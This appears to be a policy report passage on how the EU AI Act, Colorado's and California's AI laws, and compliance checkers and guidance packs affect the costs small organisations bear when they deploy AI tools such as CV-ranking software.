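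*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compares the profits of companies that sold more to European consumers with those of companies that sold less, using data on 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries. In technology industries, the more exposed companies' profits fell by 2.1% while their sales held steady, which points to compliance costs rather than lost customers. The fall faded after about a year, and there was no significant effect across all the industries together. This replaces a much larger estimate in *The GDPR effect*, a summary of Frey and Presidente's earlier results, which put the fall at 8% across the full sample.

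The effect appeared larger for small companies when Frey and Presidente measured size by staff or assets, but not when they used sales. They advise caution because their data contain mostly large and productive companies. The bank Citi funded the work.

Frey and Presidente found that companies in industries that imported more of their IT from Europe also lost profits, and they conclude that European suppliers passed on their costs. A small AI deployer could likewise pay for the AI Act through a higher subscription price, even if it did none of the paperwork.

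A rule can also make a small firm lose customers. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, estimate that the smallest tenth of 6,387 popular websites had lost 21.49% of their weekly visits after 18 months, compared with 9.04% for the largest tenth. About a quarter of the sites gained visits. The researchers think the law made it harder to find new users through targeted advertising, a problem that large, well-known sites can more easily overcome. The AI Act doesn't restrict advertising in this way, so small deployers have less reason to fear losing customers for this reason.

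### Small slaughterhouses

There is direct evidence on closures from food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) plans. Under these plans, a plant lists the steps where meat could become contaminated, sets a limit for each, such as a maximum temperature, and records that it has kept to it. The department's Economic Research Service estimated the cost at $1.1 to $1.3 billion over 20 years and warned that small firms might bear higher costs than large ones.

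Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, estimated each plant's probability of closing before, during and after the rule's introduction. Small and very small meat plants were more likely to close during the introduction than before it, but less likely afterwards. The rule made little difference to closures of small poultry plants during its introduction, though it may have affected them later.

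The meat result could mean that the rule closed plants that would otherwise have survived, or that it hurried owners who were about to stop anyway. An owner of 63 with an old building, for example, might decide that a new safety plan isn't worth starting. Suppose, with invented figures, that four small plants in a region normally close each year, or 20 over five years. If seven close in each of the two years when the rule is introduced and two in each of the next three, the total is still 20.

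As with the HACCP rules for slaughterhouses, any small organisations that give something up because of AI rules will probably do so when they have to find out what the law requires and set up their procedures, around December 2027. The comparison is less useful for estimating the size of the effect, because a slaughterhouse cannot sell meat without a HACCP plan, whereas a recruitment agency can find candidates without a CV-ranking tool.

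### Closing, withdrawing, giving up a tool or changing supplier

For an organisation that only uses AI, the cheapest way to avoid compliance costs is usually to give up the tool, so its loss is limited to what the tool is worth to it. The table shows this calculation for three organisations. All the figures, including the cost of €40 an hour, are invented, except the agency's 77 hours, which are the earlier estimate of its first-year paperwork.

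| Organisation | Value of the time the tool saves in a year | Subscription | Compliance | Yearly gain from keeping the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity that hires 10 people a year | €600 | €240 | €600 (15 hours) | −€240 |
| Recruitment agency with 180 vacancies | €10,800 | €2,400 | €3,080 (77 hours) | €5,320 |
| Small lender with 2,000 applications | €80,000 | €5,000 | €8,000 (200 hours) | €67,000 |

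The charity and the agency each get 60 CVs per vacancy, and reading them all takes three hours at three minutes each. With the tool, somebody reads the 20 it ranks highest and ten others picked at random, which takes half as long. The lender's scoring system saves an hour per application.

The charity gives up the tool and loses only the €360 a year it gained from it before the rule. The lender depends on its tool far more, so it has the strongest reason to pay for compliance. Both are therefore unlikely to close. Compliance costs would close only a firm that cannot work without the tool and earns so little that a few thousand euros decide whether it survives, such as a one-person online lender with few customers.

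In the German trial, many owners removed Google Analytics instead of correcting the setting, which supports the idea that owners drop tools of little value. But few firms would so readily cancel a tool they use every day.

Giving up a tool can also make things worse. If the charity cancels its CV tool and its manager starts pasting applications into a free chatbot, the ranking continues without instructions, logs or tested settings, and the charity may have become the provider of a high-risk system. An owner who cancels such a tool should therefore tell staff how to do the work instead.

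Suppliers are usually the ones that withdraw products. A deployer would do so only if it sold a service that depended on the tool, such as the agency's cheap "shortlist in 24 hours". Even then, the agency could raise the price or promise the list in three days instead.

Moving to a large supplier is easier than either. Many websites did something similar after the GDPR took effect. Johnson and colleagues repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing as a French user, and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the deadline, the sites used 15% fewer of these companies. They mostly kept the biggest, above all those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration in that market rose by 17%.

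By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers per site and market concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer suppliers and concentration was 6.3% higher. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have stopped worrying about being fined. The sample consisted of popular sites, which can afford better advice than a charity can.

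Small AI deployers have a stronger reason to switch, because they need their supplier's help to comply. A large software company can spread the cost of good instructions, bias tests and log exports over thousands of customers. The agency's owner may reasonably prefer such a company to a start-up that answers questions late. If many owners think the same way, small suppliers will lose customers even where their tools are better, and the suppliers that remain will have less reason to improve their terms.

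Many firms will also simply not comply. Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021), in *It may be a pain in the backside but*, cite a 2019 survey by the technology company Proton, partly funded by the EU, which found that millions of small businesses still didn't comply with the GDPR. They also interviewed 14 executives at six companies in Britain and Ireland. The small businesses found the law "overkill and overwhelming", but the interviews also revealed benefits, including more up-to-date customer databases and better information security. Six companies are too few to show how common either view is, and the interviews didn't include companies that had closed.

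### What the AI Act will cost

Most published estimates of what the AI Act will cost concern companies that build AI. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected the supplier of a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. For users, now called deployers, it estimated only the cost of staff time for human oversight, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

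At €40 an hour, €5,000 to €8,000 is 125 to 200 hours of work. The agency's total of 167 hours, or €6,680, falls in that range. Its paperwork takes 77 hours in the first year, and reading ten random CVs for each of 180 vacancies takes another 90. The Act doesn't expressly require agencies to read random CVs, so an agency that read fewer could spend less.

More than half of those hours, the 90 spent on oversight, grow with the number of vacancies, so an agency a tenth of the size would spend nine. Oversight therefore burdens small organisations less, relative to their size, than the reading, training and record-keeping do. It is also worthwhile as long as the tool saves more time than the checks take.

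The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, warned in 2021 that a small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system could face much higher costs, of up to €400,000. Most of that was for setting up a quality management system, which the Act requires of providers. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that a company that already had such a system would not need to build another. An owner who read only the headline figure could easily have concluded that using a CV tool would cost more than the firm earns.

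Later estimates have the same gap. In November 2025, when the Commission proposed what became the Digital Omnibus on AI, it expected simpler technical documentation to save companies at least €225 million a year, but deployers don't write that documentation. The Commission's 2021 figure for users also predates several duties that legislators added, such as informing candidates and, for some deployers, assessing the impact on fundamental rights.

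Small firms in the EU as a group did not retreat from AI in 2025, when the first parts of the AI Act took effect. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, the share of EU firms with 10 to 49 staff that use AI rose from about 11% in 2024 to 17% in 2025. Adoption might have grown faster without the Act, and the heaviest duties for deployers are still a year away. Eurostat's survey also leaves out firms with fewer than ten people.

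Surveys of businesses about the Act often come from companies that sell AI. Amazon Web Services, for example, commissioned one in 2025 in which roughly two-thirds of European businesses said they struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. That may well be true, but a firm can be confused by a law and still keep using the software. Janßen and colleagues more usefully asked app developers whether they had removed a product because of the rules. The equivalent for deployers would be to ask which AI tool they stopped using, when, and what they use now.

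## Should small deployers be exempt, or should everyone's duties be lighter?

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small organisation's income than of a large one's. Legislators can address this by exempting small organisations or by cutting the fixed costs for everyone. Colorado has passed a law of each kind within two years. Its 2024 act excused many small deployers from the most expensive duties. The law that replaces it on 1 January 2027 requires less of every deployer and has no exemption by size.

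### Colorado's first attempt

Senate Bill 24-205 made Colorado the first US state with a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. They also had to run a risk-management programme, write a yearly impact assessment for each system and publish a statement about these systems on their websites.

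A deployer could skip the programme, the assessment and the website statement if it met these conditions for as long as it used the system:

- It had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent staff.
- It did not train the system on its own data, and any further learning by the system used data from elsewhere.
- It used the system only for purposes that the developer had disclosed.
- It gave consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied.

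The Denver recruiter would have qualified for the exemption with an off-the-shelf CV-ranking tool. She would have lost it if she had let the supplier retrain the tool on her past placements, even if she worked alone. Even with the exemption, she would still have owed reasonable care, notices, explanations and appeals.

In 2025 the Colorado General Assembly considered *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, a bill that would have widened the staff-based exemption. It would also have relieved deployers of some duties if they used a system only to recruit outside candidates and made certain disclosures. For developers, it combined limits on outside investment (less than $10 million), annual revenue (less than $5 million), time in business (less than five years) and the number of consequential decisions their systems made. The bill failed. Legislators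 then moved the act's start from February to June 2026 and replaced the act before that date, so nobody used its exemption and there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

### Lighter duties for every deployer

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The law covers software whose output materially influences a consequential decision.

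| Deployer's duty | 2024 act, 50 staff or more | 2024 act, exempt small firm | 2026 law, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Report discrimination to the Attorney General | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
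| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Records kept for three years | Impact assessments | No | Whatever shows compliance |

Apart from record-keeping, a small firm therefore has lighter duties under the new law than it would have had with the old exemption. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, so a rejected candidate can sue over a biased decision.

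The enacted text of the new law contains no size limit, although one trade report has mentioned a 40-employee limit. Alston & Bird note that the law has no exemption for small businesses, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, adds that it applies to nonprofits.

The Colorado General Assembly exempted some organisations by sector. Most of the law does not apply to health-care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they hire staff or decide who gets financial assistance. A small clinic would have to tell patients in general terms that it uses the technology the law covers, but would not have to explain each treatment decision. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records, and lenders can add the required details to notices they already send under federal law. These provisions probably save small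 organisations more work than a headcount limit would, because each organisation can keep one procedure instead of running two.

Enforcement is also mild, at least on paper. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Until 1 January 2030, if he thinks a firm can correct a violation, he must send a notice and wait 60 days before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. For the first budget year, legislators gave his department $46,190, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. From 2028 he must report each year how many cases he filed and how many chances to correct violations he offered, with separate figures for developers and deployers. The law doesn't require a breakdown by firm size, which legislators would need to judge whether small deployers were struggling.

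### What the Attorney General's rules could add

The law is short, but it requires the Attorney General to write rules on explanations, correction and human review by the day it takes effect. His department published a draft on 11 August 2026 and a revision on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October.

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) would make explanations much more specific. The law requires a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The draft would also require the deployer to give the principal reasons, and a deployer that could not explain how the system influenced the decision would be breaking the law. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a developer on its staff that she missed a promotion because of six years of performance scores and a technical test.

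In another example, an employer interviews 10 of 87 applicants, and 77 people are due a notice. A recruitment business has far more rejections. Suppose the 12-person agency worked in Colorado, received 10,800 applications a year for its 180 vacancies, and put forward five people for each. It would owe up to 9,900 explanations, which would take 165 hours at one minute each. That is more than twice the estimated 77 hours for all its first-year paperwork in the EU. Whether the agency could manage this duty depends on the supplier's tool being able to produce accurate reasons automatically. A charity that hires ten people a year from 600 applicants would need only about ten hours even without such a feature.

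The draft's rules on data sources would also be hard on small deployers. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the October version requires deployers to name each source of personal data and presumes that they know which sources their vendors use. The law requires deployers to pass on this information only to the extent that the developer supplies it. If the presumption stays, a recruiter could be at fault for not naming a source that only her vendor knows about.

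Another presumption determines who is covered. According to *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, a briefing by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, it would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. Crenshaw objects that it would also catch a reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, and so would penalise accurate tools. That is a fair point, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, such as a recruiter's note of whom she would call, written before she opens the ranking. Without a presumption, Colorado could repeat New York City's experience, where employers largely decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers them and few publish an audit.

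Under the August draft, a deployer's size and capacity still matter in one place, when the department judges whether human review is commercially reasonable, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). This avoids a sudden jump in duties at a fixed number of staff. But a fixed limit is simpler to apply, since an owner can count her staff more easily than she can predict what an official will consider reasonable.

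### Who wanted what

Groups that usually disagree supported the bill at the Senate committee hearing on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition, the state's hospital association and a technology trade association all spoke in favour. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and several labour groups wanted amendments. The committee passed the bill 5–0. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, spoke at the hearing, but no federation of small businesses that mainly buy their software did.

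Business groups have since asked more for time than for exemptions. In the October letter, Crenshaw proposes that the duties begin at least twelve months after the final rules appear, or in stages, and that the department publish a cost estimate. The department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this does not bind it later. In an earlier letter, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) warned that small businesses would bear a disproportionate burden. The US Chamber represents businesses of all sizes, and a longer lead time would help its large members as much as its small ones. The request for a cost estimate is still reasonable, because without one neither side can show what the rules would cost a firm of 12.

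Civil-rights groups object that the legislature removed too much. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Washington privacy organisation EPIC, criticises the loss of the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, and says many of the industries most likely to use such systems are exempt. In October, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay told the department that its draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

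The two sides disagree partly because they picture different deployers. The Chamber's complaints about tracing data through layers of vendors fit a company with many systems, and EPIC's concerns about evasion fit an employer with lawyers. Neither fits a small business owner who buys one tool and would comply if given a usable form.

### The lawsuit and pressure from Washington

In April 2026 the AI company xAI asked a federal court to block the 2024 act, mainly on free-speech grounds. The US Department of Justice then moved to join the case and argued that the act breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Alston & Bird report that the Attorney General agreed not to enforce the act until he had finished writing the rules for it or the legislature had amended it.

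*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was still open in October and described enforcement as suspended. But the agreement concerned the old act, and EPIC notes that the new law drops many of the provisions at issue, which may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. A small deployer would be unwise to count on a further delay. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still gave 1 January as the start date.

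The federal government could also override state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with Polis's support, but the Senate voted to remove it from the bill. The White House has since singled out Colorado's 2024 act as burdensome in an executive order. An order cannot repeal a state law, but it can lead to lawsuits like the one the Justice Department joined. The uncertainty itself burdens small firms. An owner who had prepared for February 2026, then for June, would have written an impact assessment that the state no longer requires.

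### The EU's relief goes mostly to builders

The EU kept deployers' duties the same for firms of every size and gave small firms concessions mainly when they build AI. The original AI Act already allowed small and medium-sized (SME) providers simpler technical documentation. The July 2026 amendments also let them set up a simplified quality management system, which previously only firms with fewer than ten staff could do. These providers also get priority in the AI Office's planned "regulatory sandbox", where companies test AI under official supervision before selling it. The EU extended several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME category. It widened the quality-management concession to make compliance easier for "more innovators".

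A 12-person agency gains nothing directly from these, though they may keep small suppliers in business. Less of the relief reaches deployers.

| Relief for deployers | Only for smaller firms? | Does the agency benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Softer duty on staff AI literacy | No | Yes |
| Official support with AI literacy | Smaller firms have priority | Yes |
| Questionnaire for rights assessments, with reuse of data protection work | No | No, it owes no such assessment |
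| Later start for high-risk duties | No | Yes |
| Permission to use sensitive data in bias tests | No | In principle |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, if it breaks the rules |

The new Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, but this is of little practical use to the agency. It may process such data only where strictly necessary and where invented or anonymised data would not do. It must also protect and pseudonymise the data, keep them from other parties and delete them after use. Even if a firm of 12 could meet these conditions, it would have too few applicants for a convincing test, and it couldn't pool its records with other agencies to get a larger sample. The article creates no duty to test, so the agency can leave testing to its supplier.

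The fine cap reduces the damage from a mistake but does not reduce the hours spent on compliance. Apart from the cap and some official support, the EU has lightened deployers' work as Colorado did, by easing the rule for everybody. It has gone less far than Colorado, because Article 26 still applies in full to a one-person firm that uses a high-risk system.

### California exempts by size

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they bind only businesses already covered by the state's privacy law. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they do not apply to a company that has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and gets less than half of its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

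An agency with €1.5 million in turnover and 10,800 applicants would be below the first two thresholds. It should check the third, because clients pay it for introducing candidates. However, California's law does not generally treat sending a CV to a client at the candidate's request as a sale, because the candidate has directed the disclosure.

California's rules require more than Colorado's of businesses above the size thresholds. The business has to explain in advance how the system works, what role people play and what happens to anyone who opts out. It must then offer either the opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions that include some hiring tools. But the rules apply only where the system substantially replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a consultant understands the output, weighs it with other information and can change the result.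 Both the size thresholds and this test spare small firms, so the rules don't protect most of the people whom small employers reject using software.

### Do firms stay small to avoid a rule?

Economists have long warned that size thresholds in regulation discourage firms from growing. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

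A study of French firms used a model in which better-managed firms grow larger, and estimated that rules starting at 50 staff would have to cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour to explain why so many firms stop at 49. In the model, firms that would otherwise have had slightly more than 50 staff stay at 49, and larger ones employ fewer people than they otherwise would. The total loss came to 3.4% of GDP if wages adjusted as slowly as French wages do, or 1.3% if they could fall freely.

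The size of the effect is disputed. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much smaller bulge in French payroll records than in tax records, which suggests that some firms misreport their staff numbers instead of refusing to hire. Both responses weaken a headcount limit, but only refusing to hire holds back growth.

AI duties would probably distort growth much less than French labour law did. A firm with 50 employees who cost €40,000 each has a wage bill of €2 million, so a 2.3% tax would cost it €46,000 a year. Even if a risk programme and impact assessments cost €10,000, the incentive to stay at 49 employees would be less than a quarter as strong. The firm could also avoid the duties by giving up the AI tool, which is usually easier than turning down new business.

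A headcount limit can also exempt a company because it uses more AI. If a company with 60 staff replaces 15 of them with software that makes decisions about customers, it falls below a limit of 50 just as the law has more reason to cover it.

### Headcount, use or number of people

The harm an AI system can do depends on which decisions an organisation uses it to make and how many people they affect. The organisation's staff size is at best a rough guide to either. The four organisations below are invented.

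| Organisation | Staff | People assessed a year | Limit of 50 staff | Limit by use (hiring and credit) | Limit of 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity that hires with AI | 4 | 600 | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Recruitment agency | 12 | 10,800 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Online lender | 5 | 200,000 | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Factory that hires five people | 400 | 300 | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

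The limit based on headcount gives the worst result, because it exempts a lender that decides on 200,000 loans but covers a factory that assesses 300 applicants. A limit based on use covers all four deployers, which is right if the duties are light but excessive if each deployer must write an impact assessment.

Simple arithmetic supports setting the threshold for expensive duties by the number of people assessed. If a duty costs a fixed amount F each year and prevents harm worth h for each person assessed, it is worthwhile when the number of people exceeds F/h. If a risk programme costs €5,000 a year and prevents an average of €1 of harm per person, the threshold is 5,000 people. If the decisions are about homes or loans and the programme prevents €10 of harm per person, the threshold falls to 500. Nobody has measured h for AI systems, so these figures only illustrate how to set the threshold,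 but they do suggest that it should vary with the use.

The same reasoning does not justify exempting small firms from duties whose cost rises with the number of people affected. Rereading a CV on request costs the charity as much as rereading a loan application costs the lender, and the person who asks benefits as much. If a four-person charity rejects someone by mistake, the harm to that person is no smaller because few others applied. A website notice costs so little that an exemption would save almost nothing.

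Limits based on the number of people assessed have drawbacks too. An authority can check a firm's staff numbers more easily than the number of people the firm's software has assessed, though the supplier's logs could provide that count. A firm could also split its decisions between two companies to stay under the limit. An owner may not know in January how many people will apply by December, but using the previous year's total would solve this.

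## Do guides, templates and automated checkers help?

Even where legislators have lightened the duties, small-business owners still have to find out which ones remain and how to meet them. In a July 2026 report, Britain's Federation of Small Businesses found that 29% of small firms saw a lack of implementation know-how as a barrier to using AI, up from 17% in 2023. Only 4% of firms that had adopted new technology had received help from a government-funded service, according to CyberSmart's *AI Essentials* (2026), a commentary by a company that sells cybersecurity services. Free guides, templates and online questionnaires are the cheapest way to reach the firms that get no such help, because each extra user costs almost nothing.

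### Twelve compliance checkers

A compliance checker is an online tool that reports which parts of the AI Act apply to an AI system. The user usually answers multiple-choice questions about the system. One checker, run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 checkers and examined 12 of them. Eight of the 12 are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two are programs that analyse a model's test results or documentation.

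The researchers invented six cases and entered each one into the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. Three cases involved deployers: an employer that uses AI to read workers' emotions, an online shop with a chatbot, and a company with an email spam filter. The other three involved providers of a CV-screening tool, a general-purpose model and a research model. None of the cases matches the recruitment agency, which deploys a high-risk tool that somebody else built.

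On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge, meaning a word that signals doubt or a condition, such as "may" or "likely". The rate is 13% to 23% in the collections of text, largely scientific, that linguists use to study hedging.

Of the 220 sentences that contained a directive word such as "must" or "need", only 52 gave the user a step to take. About 135 only named a legal duty, and the remaining 33 did neither.

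The table gives the results for the three deployer cases, averaged over the reports.

| Deployer's case | What the AI Act requires | Sentences that hedge | Directive sentences with no step | Hedging in the Commission's own checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading workers' emotions | Stop, unless the purpose is medical or safety | 67% | 57% | 100% |
| Shop chatbot | Little beyond leaving the supplier's notice in place | 68% | 93% | 94% |
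| Spam filter | Nothing beyond support for staff AI literacy | 73% | 79% | 100% |

An employer using AI to read workers' emotions needs a plain instruction to stop. Four of the eight reports on that case contained no directive sentence, so the 57% comes from the other four. One of those included advice to change the system's purpose or limit it to the permitted exceptions, which is some help. The spam filter needs the simplest answer, but its reports contained the most hedging of the three cases.

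For the shop chatbot, the non-profit's checker returned "You need to follow these transparency obligations under Article 50, point 2". If "point 2" means the article's second paragraph, the duty belongs to the system's provider, not the shop.

These measures are crude. Some hedging is right, because the law often depends on facts that the checker doesn't have. Tao and colleagues suggest that a good report would include its current conclusion, the missing fact and an explanation of how that fact would change the answer. Some checkers also promise only to classify a system, so their makers may have intended them only to name the duty.

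For deployers, the checkers' omissions are a more serious problem. Ten of the 12 cover the banned practices in Article 5 and the high-risk classification in Article 6, but only five cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, and three cover the rights assessment in Article 27. The Commission's checker covered neither Article 26 nor Article 27 when the researchers examined it. Among the questionnaires, only the non-profit's covers both. The agency's owner could therefore learn from an official tool that CV ranking is high-risk without learning what the agency must do about it.

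### Why classification is easier to automate than practice

A questionnaire suits classification questions because the law is structured like a decision tree. The agency's owner can answer "Does the software rank job applicants?" and "Did you buy it or have it built?" without looking anything up. Each answer rules out some branches, and the same answers always lead to the same result, so a programmer can test every path.

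Compliance with Article 26 depends on what people do. To judge whether the agency supervises its CV tool properly, you need to know whether consultants opened the CVs, whether the overseer had time to look, and whether anyone ever overruled a score. In a questionnaire, the owner can only declare that oversight exists, and an owner who has just signed a procedure will honestly tick "yes". Programs that analyse documents get closer to evidence, but they can't detect whether staff follow the procedures described in them.

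A checker can get even the classification wrong if the user misunderstands a question. None of the 12 checkers visibly tests whether the answers are complete or contradict one another. If an owner has a 90% chance of answering each of eight questions correctly, the chance of getting all eight right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Some checkers contain questions that can lead to wrong answers. One has a yes-or-no question with a double negative. Another treats any "real-time biometric identification" as banned, although the ban covers only police use in public places. A private company that uses the technology therefore has to deny it to continue.

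ZwillGen's *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), a law firm's trial of the Commission's checker, found a similar problem. Users have to state whether their organisation is a provider or a deployer, which is what ZwillGen's clients most often need help with. The checker also counts software as an AI system only if the user ticks all five parts of the legal definition, so an owner who is unsure what "autonomy" means could wrongly conclude that the Act doesn't apply.

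The researchers who tested the 12 checkers knew the Act and worked from prepared fact sheets, so small firms would probably get worse results.

### What governments offer

The Commission's checker is part of an online platform that opened in October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). The platform also has a searchable copy of the Act and a form for sending questions to a team of experts. The form is probably the most useful part for the agency, since an expert can ask what the CV tool does and then settle who the provider is. Germany's Federal Network Agency has run a similar desk for small and medium-sized firms since July 2025, according to the law firm HÄRTING.

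There seem to be no published figures on how many small firms use either service or what they do afterwards. ZwillGen thought the Commission's checker was a promising start, but complained that its results link to articles of the Act rather than instructions for following them. ZwillGen suggested adding a short "starter pack" for each outcome, with the evidence to collect and the templates to use.

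In November 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on AI Management Essentials, a broader self-assessment questionnaire for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. DSIT later announced in *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), updated on 6 February, that it would not publish the tool or require government suppliers to complete it.

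Most of the 65 responses praised the draft, but they also explained why it didn't work for small users. The language was too technical, and builders and buyers got the same questions. Organisations that used other companies' AI often couldn't answer questions about training data or bias because they couldn't see the supplier's work. The draft also contained only questions, because the department planned to add recommended actions later. DSIT now intends to write simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI.

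DSIT declined some respondents' request that the tool refer to specific laws, because laws and standards change too often. Leaving them out makes the tool easier to maintain, but a small firm could complete all of it and still not know whether it was obeying the law.

Australia has also condensed a voluntary safety standard into six practices, such as deciding who is accountable, testing and monitoring, and maintaining human control. Its Guidance for AI Adoption has a short version for beginners and templates for an AI policy and a register of tools. The templates are the more useful part for a firm of 12, because an aim like "maintain human control" leaves the firm to work out who should do what.

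The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary AI risk framework and a supplement on generative AI, but both are for organisations of every size. NIST's quick-start guide for small businesses covers cybersecurity.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's free Cyber Action Toolkit gives small firms short tasks suited to their situation and lets them track their progress. According to CyberSmart, the centre's research with 2,500 users found that this format encouraged action more effectively than static guidance alone. The centre was evaluating its own product, and encouraging people to act doesn't necessarily make their computers more secure. Still, the result is consistent with complaints about the AI Act checkers, which give users a report but no tasks.

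### How small caterers replaced hazard analysis with a diary

Food law is an older example. Every café in the UK must have written safety procedures based on the principles of Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). *Hazard analysis approaches for certain small retail establishments*, an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, notes that small food businesses don't always have the knowledge and resources to do this.

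The UK's Food Standards Agency wrote a pack called Safer Food, Better Business. The agency's *How to use this pack* explains that the pack follows the HACCP principles but leaves out words such as "HACCP" and "hazard".

The agency's specialists have done most of the analysis in advance. The pack divides kitchen work into "safe methods" on topics such as separating foods, chilling and cleaning. The front of each sheet lists safety points, explains why each one matters, and leaves space for the owner to tick a box or write a few words about how the kitchen does it. The back explains what to do if something goes wrong and how to stop it happening again. The owner completes the sheets before opening the business.

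After that, the main record is a diary. Each day the person in charge ticks the opening and closing checks, signs to confirm that staff followed the safe methods, and writes down only what was different or went wrong. Every four weeks the owner checks the diary for recurring problems. A café whose fridge works all month has almost nothing to write. Inspectors can accept this because, according to Hyndburn Borough Council's *Safer Food Better Business (SFBB)*, the methods are already approved and the diary meets the requirement to keep records.

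The agency also publishes versions for childminders, shops, and Indian and Chinese restaurants, so few owners have to read instructions written for a different kind of business. The pack has to be kept current, and the agency commissioned a review and update in 2019.

There seems to be little public evidence on whether the pack makes kitchens safer. In the Food Standards Agency's *Baseline study with SME food businesses*, a 2015 survey of 252 small and medium-sized food firms, 86% were confident they could find the information they needed on food safety rules, but 35% wanted more help. These are opinions about food safety information in general, so they don't show whether the pack improved hygiene.

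Inspection results would be a better test, but a UK food hygiene rating depends partly on whether the business has a documented safety system. A café that adopts the pack could therefore get a better rating without changing anything in its kitchen. A fair test would compare only the scores for food handling and cleanliness.

The same approach could suit the recruitment agency, as this invented example shows.

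| Part of the pack | In a café | In the recruitment agency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe method, written once | How staff keep raw and cooked meat apart | How consultants check CVs below the cut-off |
| Opening check | The fridges are cold | The consultant has written down the criteria |
| Diary entry | Fridge failed, chicken thrown away | Qualified nurse ranked near the bottom, called her anyway |
| Four-weekly review | The same fridge has failed twice | Three entries concern career breaks |

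The comparison holds more for the format than for the content. Kitchens share well-understood dangers, and a cook can check a chicken with a temperature probe. The agency has no equivalent test for bias, and an update can change how its tool behaves overnight. No authority has yet approved a set of safe methods for CV-ranking tools, so a firm that followed an unapproved set could not be sure an inspector would accept it. Suppliers and regulators could write a set, because thousands of agencies use similar tools in similar ways.

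A good pack also has to reach people. In a later survey of small and micro food businesses, only about a quarter used the Food Standards Agency's website. Small AI deployers are probably even less likely to visit a regulator's website, because most don't think of themselves as regulated.

### Asking an AI assistant

An owner can now ask a general AI assistant what the law requires instead of filling in the questionnaires. The assistant can explain a term in everyday language, ask about missing facts, and then draft the notice to candidates, a combination no fixed questionnaire offers.

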